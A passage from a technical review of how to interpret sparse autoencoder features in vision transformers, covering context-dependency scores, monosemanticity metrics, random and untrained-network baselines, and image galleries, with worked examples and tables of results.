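| DeiT3 (trained on class labels) | 0.38 | 5.97 |
| SigLIP2 | 3.75 | 7.18 |

If all the attention in each crop fell on a single patch chosen at random, the average distance on CLIP-B/16's grid of 13 × 13 shared patches would be about 6.8, which is not far from 5.39. A shift of one patch is therefore often enough to make quite different patches the outliers, even though the patches themselves have not changed.

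Part of the gap between outliers and ordinary tokens may come from how few outliers there are. If the attention rests on three tokens and one of them moves, a third of the total moves with it, whereas many small changes among ordinary tokens are mostly offset by changes nearby. A comparison with the few ordinary tokens that receive the most attention in each crop would show how much this contributes to the gap. Larger shifts increase the distance less than one might expect. On CLIP-L/14-336px, a shift of four patches raised the distance from 5.18 to 6.88 for outliers and from 1.49 to 1.86 for ordinary tokens.

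### A score for each feature

To move from tokens to SAE features, Ro and colleagues defined the *Contextual Dependency Score* (CDS). For feature $j$ they choose the $k = 5$ images that activate it most strongly, make two crops of each, and record the feature's activation at every shared patch. This gives two maps per image, $M_{j,1}$ and $M_{j,2}$. The score is

$$\text{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{k\,D_{\text{grid}}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{EMD}\big(\mathcal N(M_{j,1}^{(i)}),\ \mathcal N(M_{j,2}^{(i)})\big), \qquad D_{\text{grid}} = (p-s)\sqrt 2 .$$

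Here EMD is the earth mover's distance, $\mathcal N$ divides a map by its sum, $p$ is the number of patches along one side of a crop, and $s$ is the shift. Dividing by $D_{\text{grid}}$, roughly the diagonal of the shared grid, makes networks with different grids comparable. For CLIP-B/16, $D_{\text{grid}}$ is $13\sqrt2 \approx 18.4$.

Suppose that in the first crop a feature has an activation of 6 on patch A and 2 on patch B, which is four columns to the right of A. Patch C is three rows below B, so it is five patch widths from A. The table shows three possible outcomes in the second crop.

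| Activations in the second crop | Earth mover's distance | Score for this image |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on A, 1 on B | 0 | 0 |
| 4 on A, 4 on B | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 0.05 |
| Everything on C | 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.5 | 0.24 |

In the first outcome, the feature loses half its strength but still gets a perfect score, because $\mathcal N$ removes the strength before the comparison. The CDS therefore measures whether a feature stays in place. It doesn't measure how much the activation at a given patch changes, which someone naming the feature after that patch would want to know. If the feature vanishes from one crop, its map sums to zero and the CDS is undefined. Averaging over images can also hide an occasional large jump. For example, one image at 0.5 and four at zero give a score of 0.1.

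In all three CLIP models, most features fall in one large peak at low scores, with smaller peaks at higher scores. Ro and colleagues set the boundary between low and high scores at 0.14 for CLIP-B/16, 0.20 for CLIP-L/14 and 0.13 for CLIP-L/14-336px. A score of 0.14 corresponds to an average movement of 2.6 patches. The shares of features with high scores are 29%, 15% and 32%, respectively. DINOv2, DeiT3 and SigLIP2 show a similar pattern.

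The high-score features are active mainly on outlier tokens. In CLIP-B/16, their average activation as a group was 83 on outlier tokens and 1.7 on ordinary ones, while the low-score group averaged 10 on outliers and 32 on ordinary tokens. CLIP-L/14-336px is an exception, with the low-score group also more active on outliers (89, against 51 on ordinary tokens). Ro and colleagues suspect that this model's outliers share features with ordinary background patches.

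Outlier tokens summarise a whole scene but use few features. The section on theory raised the opposite possibility, that such tokens would need many, as a potential problem for identifiability. In CLIP-B/16, an outlier token uses 13 active features on average, compared with 30 over all tokens, and the SAE misses 2% of the variance, compared with 10%. In DINOv2-Base, the outliers use about seven features. They probably resemble one another closely, so a few strong directions describe most of each one.

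### Removing the stable or the unstable features

To find out what the two groups contain, Ro and colleagues subtracted each group's share of the reconstruction from the patch tokens and trained a new linear probe (a single-layer classifier) on what was left. The tasks were ImageNet classification, segmentation (labelling every pixel) and estimating depth from a single photograph. The segmentation score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions.

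| Network and features removed | Classification (% correct) | Segmentation (% overlap) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16, none | 74.8 | 25.9 | 0.884 |
| CLIP-B/16, high-score | 75.5 | 26.0 | 0.862 |
| CLIP-B/16, low-score | 64.9 | 11.7 | 0.948 |
| CLIP-L/14, none | 80.8 | 26.7 | 0.803 |
| CLIP-L/14, high-score | 81.3 | 26.4 | 0.799 |
| CLIP-L/14, low-score | 78.3 | 13.9 | 0.888 |
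| CLIP-L/14-336px, none | 80.7 | 24.9 | 0.806 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px, high-score | 82.1 | 24.0 | 0.789 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px, low-score | 82.9 | 15.5 | 0.883 |

The result is clearest for segmentation, where removing the low-score features reduces the overlap by 38% to 55%, while removing the high-score features barely changes it. Labeling every pixel requires information that stays at its location in the image, and the low-score features evidently carry most of it. The same happened with DINOv2, DeiT3 and SigLIP2. However, the low-score group makes up 68% to 85% of each CLIP dictionary and accounts for most of the activation on ordinary tokens, so removing it takes away much more than removing the high-score group does. Removing a random group of features with the same total activation would be a useful control.

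On CLIP-L/14-336px, the classification probe improved whichever group of features Ro and colleagues removed, and it improved most when they removed the low-score features. The high-score features of this model must therefore contain much information about the class. Since the probe improved in every case, a gain after removal doesn't show that the removed features were useless. Subtracting a few dominant directions may make the remaining vector easier for a linear probe to classify.

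The depth test provides little evidence about global context, because the probe also received the intact class token. In all three tasks the probe was newly trained, so the experiment shows what information the tokens contain, not whether CLIP uses it.

### Position, location and meaning

The shift also moves every shared patch to a new place on the grid, so the score mixes the effects of position and context. For example, a feature for "upper left corner of the picture" would move with the frame even if it did not depend on any other patch.

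Two variations of the experiment could show whether a feature depends on context or on position. The first would keep the shared patches at the same grid positions and change only the border strip, for instance by taking it from another photograph. A feature that is unstable under this change depends on context. The second would move the positional vectors along with the image content, so that each shared patch keeps its original vector. If a feature becomes stable in this test, it was responding to position.

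A feature with a high score may also have kept its meaning. Suppose a feature stands for "beach scene" and is active on whichever patch of sky happens to be the outlier. After the shift, it may be active on a patch of sky ten columns away and still indicate a beach. The classification results support this possibility, since the probe averages over all patches and so ignores where a feature is active. In the examples that Ro and colleagues show, some high-score features respond to related images, but others respond to images with no obvious theme. A direct test of meaning would compare a feature's largest activation anywhere in the first crop with its largest activation anywhere in the second.

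Low scores should be interpreted with the same care. Since 86% of the patches stay in the input, a feature can depend heavily on surroundings that appear in both crops and still not change. Comparing the crops only reveals dependence on the border or on position.

The SAE objective adds another source of noise. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that it does not reward neighbouring patches for using the same feature, so a feature's map can have holes inside the object it is supposed to cover. When a hole appears in one crop but not the other, the map changes even if the underlying tokens are nearly the same.

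### From the active patch to its cause

Han and colleagues traced activations backwards through CLIP-ViT-L/14 instead of changing the surroundings. They treated the activation of one SAE feature at one token as the output to explain. They then used AttnLRP to pass this value back through the SAE encoder and the transformer, layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs at each step according to their contribution. This gave every image patch a relevance value. They traced the "despair" feature's activation on the floor to spilled pills, but it also required a frowning face. The "roaring face" feature required eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth.

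Such a map is only an estimate, so Han and colleagues check it with an insertion test. They start with a blank image, add patches in order of relevance, and measure how quickly the feature's activation recovers. Then they repeat the test, adding patches in order of activation.

For example, a feature might be most active on the floor but need both the pills and the face. If ranking by relevance puts the pills and the face first, the activation is 0%, 100% and 100% of its full value after one, two and three patches, an average of 67%. If ranking by activation puts the floor first, the values are 0%, 0% and 100%, an average of 33%. In tests across the layers, ranking by relevance restored the activation much faster than ranking by activation. AttnLRP also did better than three other attribution methods. The gain was modest for features that are active on their own subject.

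The test shows that the chosen patches are enough to restore the activation, but not that the feature needs them in the full photograph, where other patches could take their place. A few patches on a blank canvas are about as unlike a normal photograph as ACE's grey frames, although this affects both rankings equally.

Attribution is also limited because it can only point to things in the picture. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons that respond to the absence of a concept, meaning that adding the concept to the image lowers their activation. A positive connection from "red fur" and a negative one from "spaniel snout" are enough to make a neuron that is most active on red fur without a spaniel's snout, which helps to identify an Irish setter. On a photograph of a setter, an attribution map shows the fur but can't show the absence of a spaniel's snout.

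Hesse and colleagues propose computing attributions for the same neuron on images of other classes, where the snout has a negative attribution, and generating images that minimise the neuron's activation. With an SAE, one would have to apply both methods to the encoder's output before ReLU or TopK, which hide how far below the threshold a feature has been pushed. Absences also complicate the crop experiment, because a feature could appear in the second crop as a result of the shift cutting something out of view.

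Some DINOv2 features are even harder to interpret from the patches where they are active. *Into the Rabbit Hull*, by Fel and colleagues, describes "Elsewhere" features, which are active everywhere except on a particular object and which a linear classifier uses to recognise that object. If such a feature is active on the grass around a rabbit and helps to identify the rabbit, it must also depend on information from other patches. Anyone who looked only at the active patches would call it "grass" or "background". It might well still have a low Contextual Dependency Score, because the rabbit is in both crops and the feature is active on the same background in both.

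### When the pixels are gone

If a network can infer a concept from its surroundings, erasing the concept from the image may not erase it from the activations. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* by editing photographs with an image generator. For example, they removed the sea and the freight from pictures of ships, sometimes replacing the sea with dirt or grass, and removed the driver and the car park from pictures of cars.

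Canizales and colleagues chose concepts whose deletion from the network's internal vector changed its prediction. When they deleted these concepts from the pixels instead, 96% of the edited images kept their original class, seemingly because the concepts were still present internally. They measured a concept's strength as the cosine between the image's vector and a vector that CLIP computes from captions such as "a photo of the sea", and this strength remained positive after the edit. They tentatively conclude that vision encoders infer concepts from context.

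Part of the result has a simpler explanation. Captions about ships and captions about the sea probably have similar vectors, so any picture of a ship may have a positive cosine with "sea", even one taken in a dry dock. The cosine for such pictures would be a good baseline, and it would also help to measure how much the cosine drops after the edit. The measurements also use one vector per image and concepts defined by text, whereas an SAE feature has an activation at each patch. Running the edited images through a patch-level SAE would show whether a "sea" feature stays active on the dirt under the ship.

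### Tokens that belong to no patch

Some newer vision transformers include *registers*, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image and take over the role of the outliers. In a DINOv2 model with four registers, Fel and colleagues found register-specific features that capture properties of the whole scene, such as illumination and motion blur.

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs at layer 8 of two small DINOv2 models, using the registers of one and the outlier tokens of the other, which had no registers. A vision-language model then described each feature from the nine image patches on which it was most active. It described register features mostly in terms of objects and other high-level content, and outlier features in terms of background and texture. Varma and colleagues suggest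 that outliers act as a "texture sink".

This appears to contradict the earlier finding that outliers summarise the whole image, but the labels are based only on the patch at each token's position. An outlier usually sits on a piece of sky or wall, so it will be labelled sky or wall whatever the token contains. Varma and colleagues also compared the features with text concepts in CLIP's embedding space and found a similar division. That is somewhat better evidence, though attribution maps for the outlier features would be better still.

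Their ablations are more puzzling. Switching off the five most active features in the registers lowered the similarity between the network's original and altered patch representations by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for outlier tokens. But switching off the five *least* active features in the registers lowered it by 47.05%. Since the choice of features made almost no difference, the large drop is not strong evidence that the register features matter.

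The procedure may explain this. Varma and colleagues describe decoding the altered features and replacing the original token with the result. Unlike Stevens and colleagues, they apparently don't add back the reconstruction error. The SAEs for these special tokens were poor, with a cosine of about 0.63 between original and reconstruction, so the replacement alone could cause most of the damage. But the SAE for outliers was equally poor and the same procedure barely affected the network, so the registers as a whole do seem to matter more. This fits a separate test, in which replacing one register with its average value had almost no effect, but replacing a second as well caused a drop of about 0.50. These results concern whole tokens, however, and provide very little evidence about any particular feature in them.

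### Which features a patch can explain

A patch is enough to interpret a feature if the cause of the activation lies in the patch. This is most likely for edges, textures and small parts such as an eye, especially in early layers, where Han and colleagues found mismatches between active and relevant patches only for features of the class token. In later layers, a low Contextual Dependency Score is a reasonable first filter, but the activation should also keep its strength as well as its location when the surroundings change, and the relevant patches should be the active patch itself or its close neighbours.

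Features for whole objects are an intermediate case. A "dog" feature that is active on a patch of fur may be named correctly, since the fur belongs to a dog, but still depend on the head being visible. Someone who looks only at the patch can then give the feature a usable label but can't tell when it will fail.

For the remaining kinds of feature, the patch where a feature is active can mislead readers about what it represents. Features of outlier tokens describe the scene but are active at an arbitrary place in it, and features of registers have no location in the image. "Elsewhere" features and features that respond to an absence are active on patches that don't contain the thing they depend on. Other features combine several parts of the image, such as the feature for "three" that Han and colleagues found, which no single patch could show.

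The number of features in these groups is hard to estimate. In CLIP-L/14, Ro and colleagues assigned 15% of the last layer's features to the high-score group, and Han and colleagues judged about 14% of the features they inspected at layer 22 of the same architecture to be non-local. The agreement may well be a coincidence, because one method detects movement and the other detects a distant cause, and an "Elsewhere" feature could meet the first criterion but not the second. Applying both methods to the same dictionary would settle this. With several seeds, the experiment could also show whether context-dependent features are the ones that fail to return after retraining.

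## Scores of meaning and the baselines that test them

A dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features, too many to trace or crop one by one, so researchers score features automatically. With labels, they can check whether a feature picks out a known object, as the collage benchmark does, but most features stand for patterns that nobody has labelled. For these, they can instead measure how much the images that activate a feature resemble one another. This score is informative only if meaningless features score low. Testing this requires null models, such as SAEs with random parts or SAEs trained on a network that has learned nothing.

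### The Monosemanticity Score

A feature is monosemantic if it stands for one thing. Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), measure this with the *Monosemanticity Score* (MS). They run a large set of images through a second vision network, the judge, which turns each image into a vector. Let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity between the judge's vectors for images $n$ and $m$, and let $\tilde a_n$ be the feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The score is

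$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m},$$

an average similarity in which a pair of images counts only as much as the feature is active on both.

Suppose A and B are photographs of parrots with a similarity of 0.8, and C is a photograph of a ruler with a similarity of 0.1 to each parrot photograph. A fourth image has zero activation, so it adds nothing to either sum.

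| Feature | Activation on A, B, C | Weighted similarities | Total weight | MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly parrots | 1, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.676 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| Parrots and rulers | 1, 0.8, 1 | 0.820 | 2.60 | 0.32 |

Pach and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on CLIP's class token, so the results describe features of whole images, not of patches. When scored with DINOv2, the best neuron in CLIP's last layer reached 0.01. The best SAE feature reached 0.57 when the dictionary had as many features as the layer has neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. But each of these scores comes from a single feature, and a wider dictionary is more likely to contain an extreme one. A feature that is active on only two nearly identical photographs also scores close to 1. The average scores in the paper's appendix are much lower, at 0.12 and 0.13 for the same two dictionaries.

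Sparsity had a larger effect on the average. The average was 0.37 with one active feature per image, but the SAE captured only 31% of the variance. With fifty, the average fell to 0.07 and the SAE captured 75%.

The comparison with raw neurons is also less informative than it looks. Suppose ten of 1,000 images are parrots with a similarity of 0.8 to one another, and all other similarities are zero. A feature that is fully active on the parrots and inactive elsewhere scores 0.8. A neuron that is fully active on the parrots but has a rescaled activation of 0.5 on everything else scores below 0.001, because the roughly 490,000 pairs of other images outweigh the 45 pairs of parrots. This activation pattern is plausible for a neuron with both positive and negative values, since rescaling moves its middle values to around 0.5. The two scores differ even though the feature and the neuron have the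 same ten most activating images.

A dense neuron therefore scores about as low as one that is equally active on every image, no matter which images activate it most. This seems to have happened in CLIP's last layer, where the raw neurons' scores average 0.0135 with a standard deviation of only 0.0002. The increase in score from neurons to SAE features thus partly measures sparsity, which the SAE has by design. A fairer comparison would make the raw neurons equally sparse by keeping only their largest activations.

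Pach and colleagues also checked the score against human judgement. They showed people the 16 most activating images for each of two features and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Across 1,000 pairs of features, the majority of three annotators agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement rose from 57% for features whose scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% for differences above 0.8. The researchers deliberately included similar numbers of small and large differences, but two features drawn at random from one dictionary would typically differ by about 0.2, where agreement was roughly 70%. The study supports the score as a measure of how similar the top images look to people, but it did not test whether the feature responds to whatever the images have in common.

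### The choice of judge

The scale of the score depends largely on the judge. When Pach and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a smaller CLIP model as the judge, the average for raw neurons rose from 0.01 to 0.48, and the average for a typical SAE on the last layer rose from 0.16 to 0.59. The neurons and the SAE were unchanged, but the cosine similarity between two unrelated photographs is much higher under CLIP. It is better to report the score as a position between the *uniform level*, which is the average similarity of all pairs of images, and 1. If the raw neurons' average stands in for the uniform level, the SAE is 15% of the way up with DINOv2 as the judge and 21% with CLIP, so most of the difference between its two scores disappears.

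The choice of judge seems to matter less for comparing features within a dictionary. On the same pairs of features, the two judges' rates of agreement with people were within six percentage points of each other at every size of difference.

Comparisons between vision networks are less reliable. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained on DINOv2 with SAEs trained on VideoMAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of videos. When each network's own vectors were used to score its features, VideoMAE scored about 0.97 and DINOv2 between 0.32 and 0.37. When CLIP's vectors were used for both, every SAE scored 0.67 or 0.68. VideoMAE probably gives almost any two clips similar vectors, which would raise every score computed from them. The near-identical CLIP scores are suspicious too. CLIP could be giving any two of these clips about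 that much similarity, in which case the score wouldn't measure anything about the features.

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that uses no judge and depends only on the coherence of the SAE's own activations. This removes the judge's influence, but also the only outside check on whether the images are alike.

### Scores that mostly describe the vision network

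If scores differ so much between networks, a study of a single network may reveal little about SAEs in general. Gohil, Sheng and Feng (*ViSAEBench*, 2026) tested this with 60 SAEs trained on ImageNet activations from five vision transformers. These networks, or backbones, share the ViT-B design but came from four kinds of pretraining. The researchers scored every SAE on seven metrics and calculated what share of the variation in each metric the choice of backbone explains. This share would be 100% if all SAEs on the same backbone had the same score.

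The backbone explained more than 90% of the variance on three metrics and more than 60% on five. The SAE's settings explained the most variance only for reconstruction error. These percentages depend on how widely the settings varied, since a narrow range of dictionary sizes or sparsity levels would leave little for the settings to explain. They may also include the judge's effect if a metric measures similarity in each backbone's own space. Even so, a high score on DINOv2 is weak evidence of how the same method would score on another network.

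In every configuration that Gohil and colleagues tested, SAE features from MAE, the network trained to fill in hidden patches, showed no more spatial structure than chance, while features from the other four backbones had strong spatial structure. A "dog" feature has spatial structure if the patches where it is active form a connected region rather than being scattered. The earlier probe results were also much weaker on MAE than on DINOv2. MAE's tokens may hold more detail about individual patches and less about the objects they belong to.

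Gohil and colleagues also found that a good score on one metric did not guarantee a good score on another. Monosemanticity did not predict fine-grained classification performance. This makes sense because a "small brown bird" feature can have very similar top images and still be useless for telling two species of sparrow apart. Across backbones, reconstruction and preserved performance on later tasks had a rank correlation of −0.70. Gohil and colleagues call this a conflict, which implies that they scored both so that higher is better. Backbones whose activations an SAE reconstructs better therefore tend to lose more performance on later tasks.

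A few extreme activations could produce such a conflict. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a vision model in which a single direction holds 96.2% of the variance, so an SAE that captures this direction and little else looks excellent. The SAE for this model missed 1.3% of the total variance, but 34% of the variance outside that direction. In a model pretrained with registers, where no direction dominates, the corresponding figures were 43% and 44%. The first SAE looks more than thirty times as accurate as the second by total variance, but the two are fairly close on the rest of the signal.

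How a vision network is trained can determine how its SAEs behave, even when the architecture and type of data stay the same. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* describes 64 very small vision transformers (ViT-Tiny) trained on traffic signs with different settings. The most influential setting was weight decay, a training penalty that keeps the vision network's own weights small. In runs that varied only weight decay, the SAEs' behavior changed sharply near a value of 0.01. Below this threshold, the SAEs reused the same small set of features for most images, while above it they used a diverse set. Across all 64 models, SAEs with higher monosemanticity and fewer dead features also preserved more of the classifier's performance in deep layers, as measured by cross-entropy loss.

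This penalty differs from the one Jedryszek and Crook applied to the SAE's weights, and it acts before anyone trains an SAE. Traffic signs have few shapes and colours, so the threshold may be different, or may not exist, for networks trained on ordinary photographs. Researchers usually study networks they did not train, so they can't tell whether a poor dictionary results from the SAE or from a training setting someone else chose.

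### Random directions in language models

None of these comparisons shows what a meaningless dictionary would score. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built such dictionaries for the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In one version, the atoms are fixed random directions, and training adjusts only the encoder. In another, the encoder weights are random and fixed, so chance largely determines which inputs activate a feature. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

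They scored interpretability automatically. A language model reads up to 15 of the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description of the feature. Another copy of the model receives 100 other texts, half of which activate the feature, and uses the description to predict which ones do. Average accuracy was 0.90 for fully trained SAEs and 0.87 for soft-frozen ones. The table gives the other results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

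| BatchTopK SAE (language) | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random atoms | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept, such as a text's sentiment, and guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing tests whether changing features can make the model answer that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

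No random version matches the trained SAE on every measure. Random atoms come close on probing but fall well behind on editing, and soft-frozen atoms do the reverse. Korznikov and colleagues found that the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better on probing or editing in 41 of 60. With only three seeds per comparison, the tests could easily have missed real differences in the other 19.

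The near-match on interpretability may also reflect real learning, because a cosine of 0.8 with the random start leaves 36% of an atom's squared length free to point in other directions. If $r$ is the random start and $f$ is a true feature perpendicular to it, the atom $0.8r + 0.6f$ satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with $f$, a value that would almost never occur by chance in 2,304 dimensions. The encoder is unconstrained and can learn to detect $f$ exactly. Since the interpretability score depends only on when a feature is active, a soft-frozen feature can score highly by detecting a true feature. The fixed random encoder is a stricter null model for this score, and about 30% of its features still scored above 0.7. A good score for an individual feature is therefore weak evidence that training found it.

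### When the true features are known

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features. Each vector had an average of 20 active features, and some features were active far more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance. Three of them, including BatchTopK and JumpReLU, recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%.

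Good reconstruction is possible with so few features because the SAEs mainly recovered the most common ones. The features' probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^{-5.5}$ to $10^{-1.2}$, so the most common fraction $q$ of features accounts for about

$$1 - 10^{-4.3q}$$

of all activations. For $q$ between 0.07 and 0.09, this is 50% to 59%. For TopK's 43%, it is almost 99%. The features that TopK missed are so rare that together they make up about one activation in seventy. This agrees with the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues, according to which a dictionary finds the common atoms first.

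Rarity can't explain every failure to recover features, though. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance. A dictionary can therefore explain most of the variance and still be almost entirely wrong. But this test is unusually hard. The theory section's $k \log(m/k)$ should be well below the number of dimensions, and here it is about 101 in a space of 100 dimensions. For the CLIP dictionary, it is much smaller relative to the number of dimensions, so real vision features may be easier to recover than these synthetic ones.

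### Untrained transformers

The null model can also replace the network instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They generated a description of each feature, then asked a language model to use the description to tell correctly marked words from incorrectly marked ones. The scores of trained and random networks overlapped for the largest models, while the gap was wider for small models.

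In a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the vector for every word with fresh noise each time the word appeared. The scores fell to near chance, so the scoring method was not simply lenient. A random network with fixed word vectors still turns the same word into similar activations, so an SAE can find a feature for the word "Paris". The description "the word Paris" is then correct and predicts the feature's activations very well, even though the feature required no learning.

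Trained networks do differ in the kind of features they produce. Heap and colleagues measured how a feature's total activation is spread over different words, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_w p_w \ln p_w,$$

where $p_w$ is the share of the activation that falls on word $w$. A feature that responds only to "Paris" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight city names has $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers combine different words with related meanings. In random models it stayed low. This is good evidence that some features depend on learned computation, although a high entropy alone is not enough, because the noise control had a high entropy too. A feature has to respond to varied inputs and also have a description that predicts its activations.

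### The same checks in vision

The results on untrained transformers and the scores for random SAEs above all come from language models. In vision, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs on four layers of CLIP, but only by looking at images, without scoring them. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 looked clearer than the random ones, while many in layers 5 and 7 remained ambiguous.

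*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides a more direct replication using satellite data. It applies the Monosemanticity Score (MS) to SAEs trained on vectors that each summarise a place on Earth. SAEs with fixed random atoms scored 83% to 87% as far above the uniform level as the trained SAEs did. The raw dimensions and the principal components stayed at the uniform level, which supports the suspicion that the score mainly separates sparse features from dense ones. The percentage could differ for DINOv2 or CLIP, because satellite images are more uniform than photographs and a vector summarising a place is not a patch token. But the finding is close enough to the original use of the score that any MS reported for a vision SAE should come with a random baseline.

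Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on patch tokens from DINOv2 and SigLIP, along with versions whose atoms stayed random.

| Vision network | Trained: variance explained | Trained: active features per token | Random atoms: variance explained | Random atoms: active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 89.5% | 552 | 81.5% | 1,177 |
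| SigLIP, layer 11 | 90.4% | 223 | 86.0% | 929 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many atoms | 95.5% | 76 | 89.3% | 389 |

Random atoms explain more than 80% of the variance in every case, but they need two to five times as many active features as learned directions. Explained variance alone doesn't show how much sparser the learned code is.

Li also tried a test that random dictionaries fail. Li removed one feature from the vision network's activations and, separately, removed its closest match in a second SAE. A pair passes if the two resulting changes in the network's output differ by at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs from two trained SAEs passed, depending on the network and layer. When the second SAE had random atoms, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any of the three settings.

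That zero is almost guaranteed, however. If two atoms have a cosine of $c$, the squared difference between the vectors they contribute is at least $1 - c^2$ times the first one's squared size, so meeting Li's limit requires a cosine of at least about 0.87 at the layer itself. The best match among 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.15. In a more informative control, Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches. None of the 4,608 pairs passed, so a pair does not pass merely because both atoms are trained. The test shows that two SAEs found the same thing, but not whether that thing has a meaning.

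The test on untrained language models appears to have no vision counterpart. It would be easy to create one by training SAEs on a vision transformer with random weights. The features might look surprisingly good, because even random weights map similar patches to similar tokens, so an SAE could find features for blue sky, grass and brick. To identify features that depend on training, one could cluster patches by their raw pixels and calculate the entropy of each feature's activations over clusters instead of words. A wheel feature that responds to wheels of many colours and sizes would have higher entropy than a blue-patch feature.

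ViSAEBench already offers some evidence from vision that learning matters. MAE and the other four networks share a design, and Gohil and colleagues trained the SAEs on the same images. If spatial structure came only from the photographs or the SAE method, MAE's features should have it too, so what the networks learned must account for at least part of the difference. The weight-decay threshold is further evidence, since changing one training setting was enough to change how diverse the features were.

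### What a gallery of patches can show

Most people encounter an SAE feature through a gallery, a grid of the patches or images on which the feature is most active. A coherent gallery is weaker evidence than it seems if meaningless features often produce one too. Suppose 80% of trained features and 60% of random ones have coherent galleries. Seeing one then raises the odds that the feature is a trained one by a factor of only $0.8/0.6 \approx 1.3$. If only 5% of random features had coherent galleries, the factor would be 16. Researchers rarely show the galleries of random features, so readers can't tell how strong the evidence is.

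Galleries also show only the images that activate a feature most strongly. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), a vision-language model judged whether a neuron's top images shared a single theme. The proportion of neurons that passed fell as the model was given more images. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a more demanding approach for CLIP that includes images from the middle and lower parts of the activation range as well as the top.

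The choice of dataset can matter as much as the number of images. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in a language model whose top sentences in one dataset looked like song titles. Its top sentences from Wikipedia had nothing to do with songs. Many neurons showed a clear pattern in each dataset, but the pattern changed from one dataset to another. Similarly, the "Brazil" feature in the vision model DINOv2 turned out to favour lamps. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) shows that one can build a network in which a unit's top images are unrelated to what usually activates it. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but the result means that top images are not guaranteed to be representative.

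A gallery is more convincing if it helps predict how the feature responds to new images. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a language model that accepts images receives a feature's gallery and predicts which of two other images activates the feature more. The benchmark covers 1,000 features with five pairs of images each, and random guessing would be right half the time. Some galleries also include the images with the lowest activations, which can rule out a theme that is too broad, such as "grass" when active and inactive images both show grass.

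Accurate prediction doesn't show which part of the image a feature depends on. *Sparse Groundings* describes two controls for claims about objects. One keeps the positions of the object's patches but removes the image content, and the other uses the same number of background patches without the object. Across six vision encoders and two SAE dictionaries, these controls changed the conclusions in three places. If a feature can be read just as well from blank patches, it is tracking position, even if many images in its gallery show the object.

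The metrics also need checking. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard benchmark for language-model SAEs by repeating each measurement on the same SAE and by using synthetic SAEs of known quality. Two metrics failed several of these checks. Vision researchers could run the same audit on ViSAEBench's seven metrics. They could also run the prediction test on features with random atoms to measure how much of the test's accuracy depends on training the dictionary.

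## Comparison with the known structure of InceptionV1

A null model can show that a feature depends on what a network learned, but not that it matches anything the network computes. Testing for such a match requires a network that researchers already partly understand, and InceptionV1 is the best candidate in vision. Before anyone trained an SAE on it, researchers had described many of its neurons by hand, traced the weights between some of them and found that its parallel branches tend to specialise. An SAE receives none of these descriptions, so agreement with them would be evidence that its features match what the network computes. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the descriptions are of individual neurons, which may be the wrong units.

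### Branches and curve detectors

Most of InceptionV1 consists of nine modules, named mixed3a to mixed5b. Each module sends its input through four parallel branches. Three end in 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions, and the fourth begins with max pooling. The module concatenates the four outputs into one activation vector per position. In mixed3b this vector has 480 entries, and 96 of them come from the 5×5 branch.

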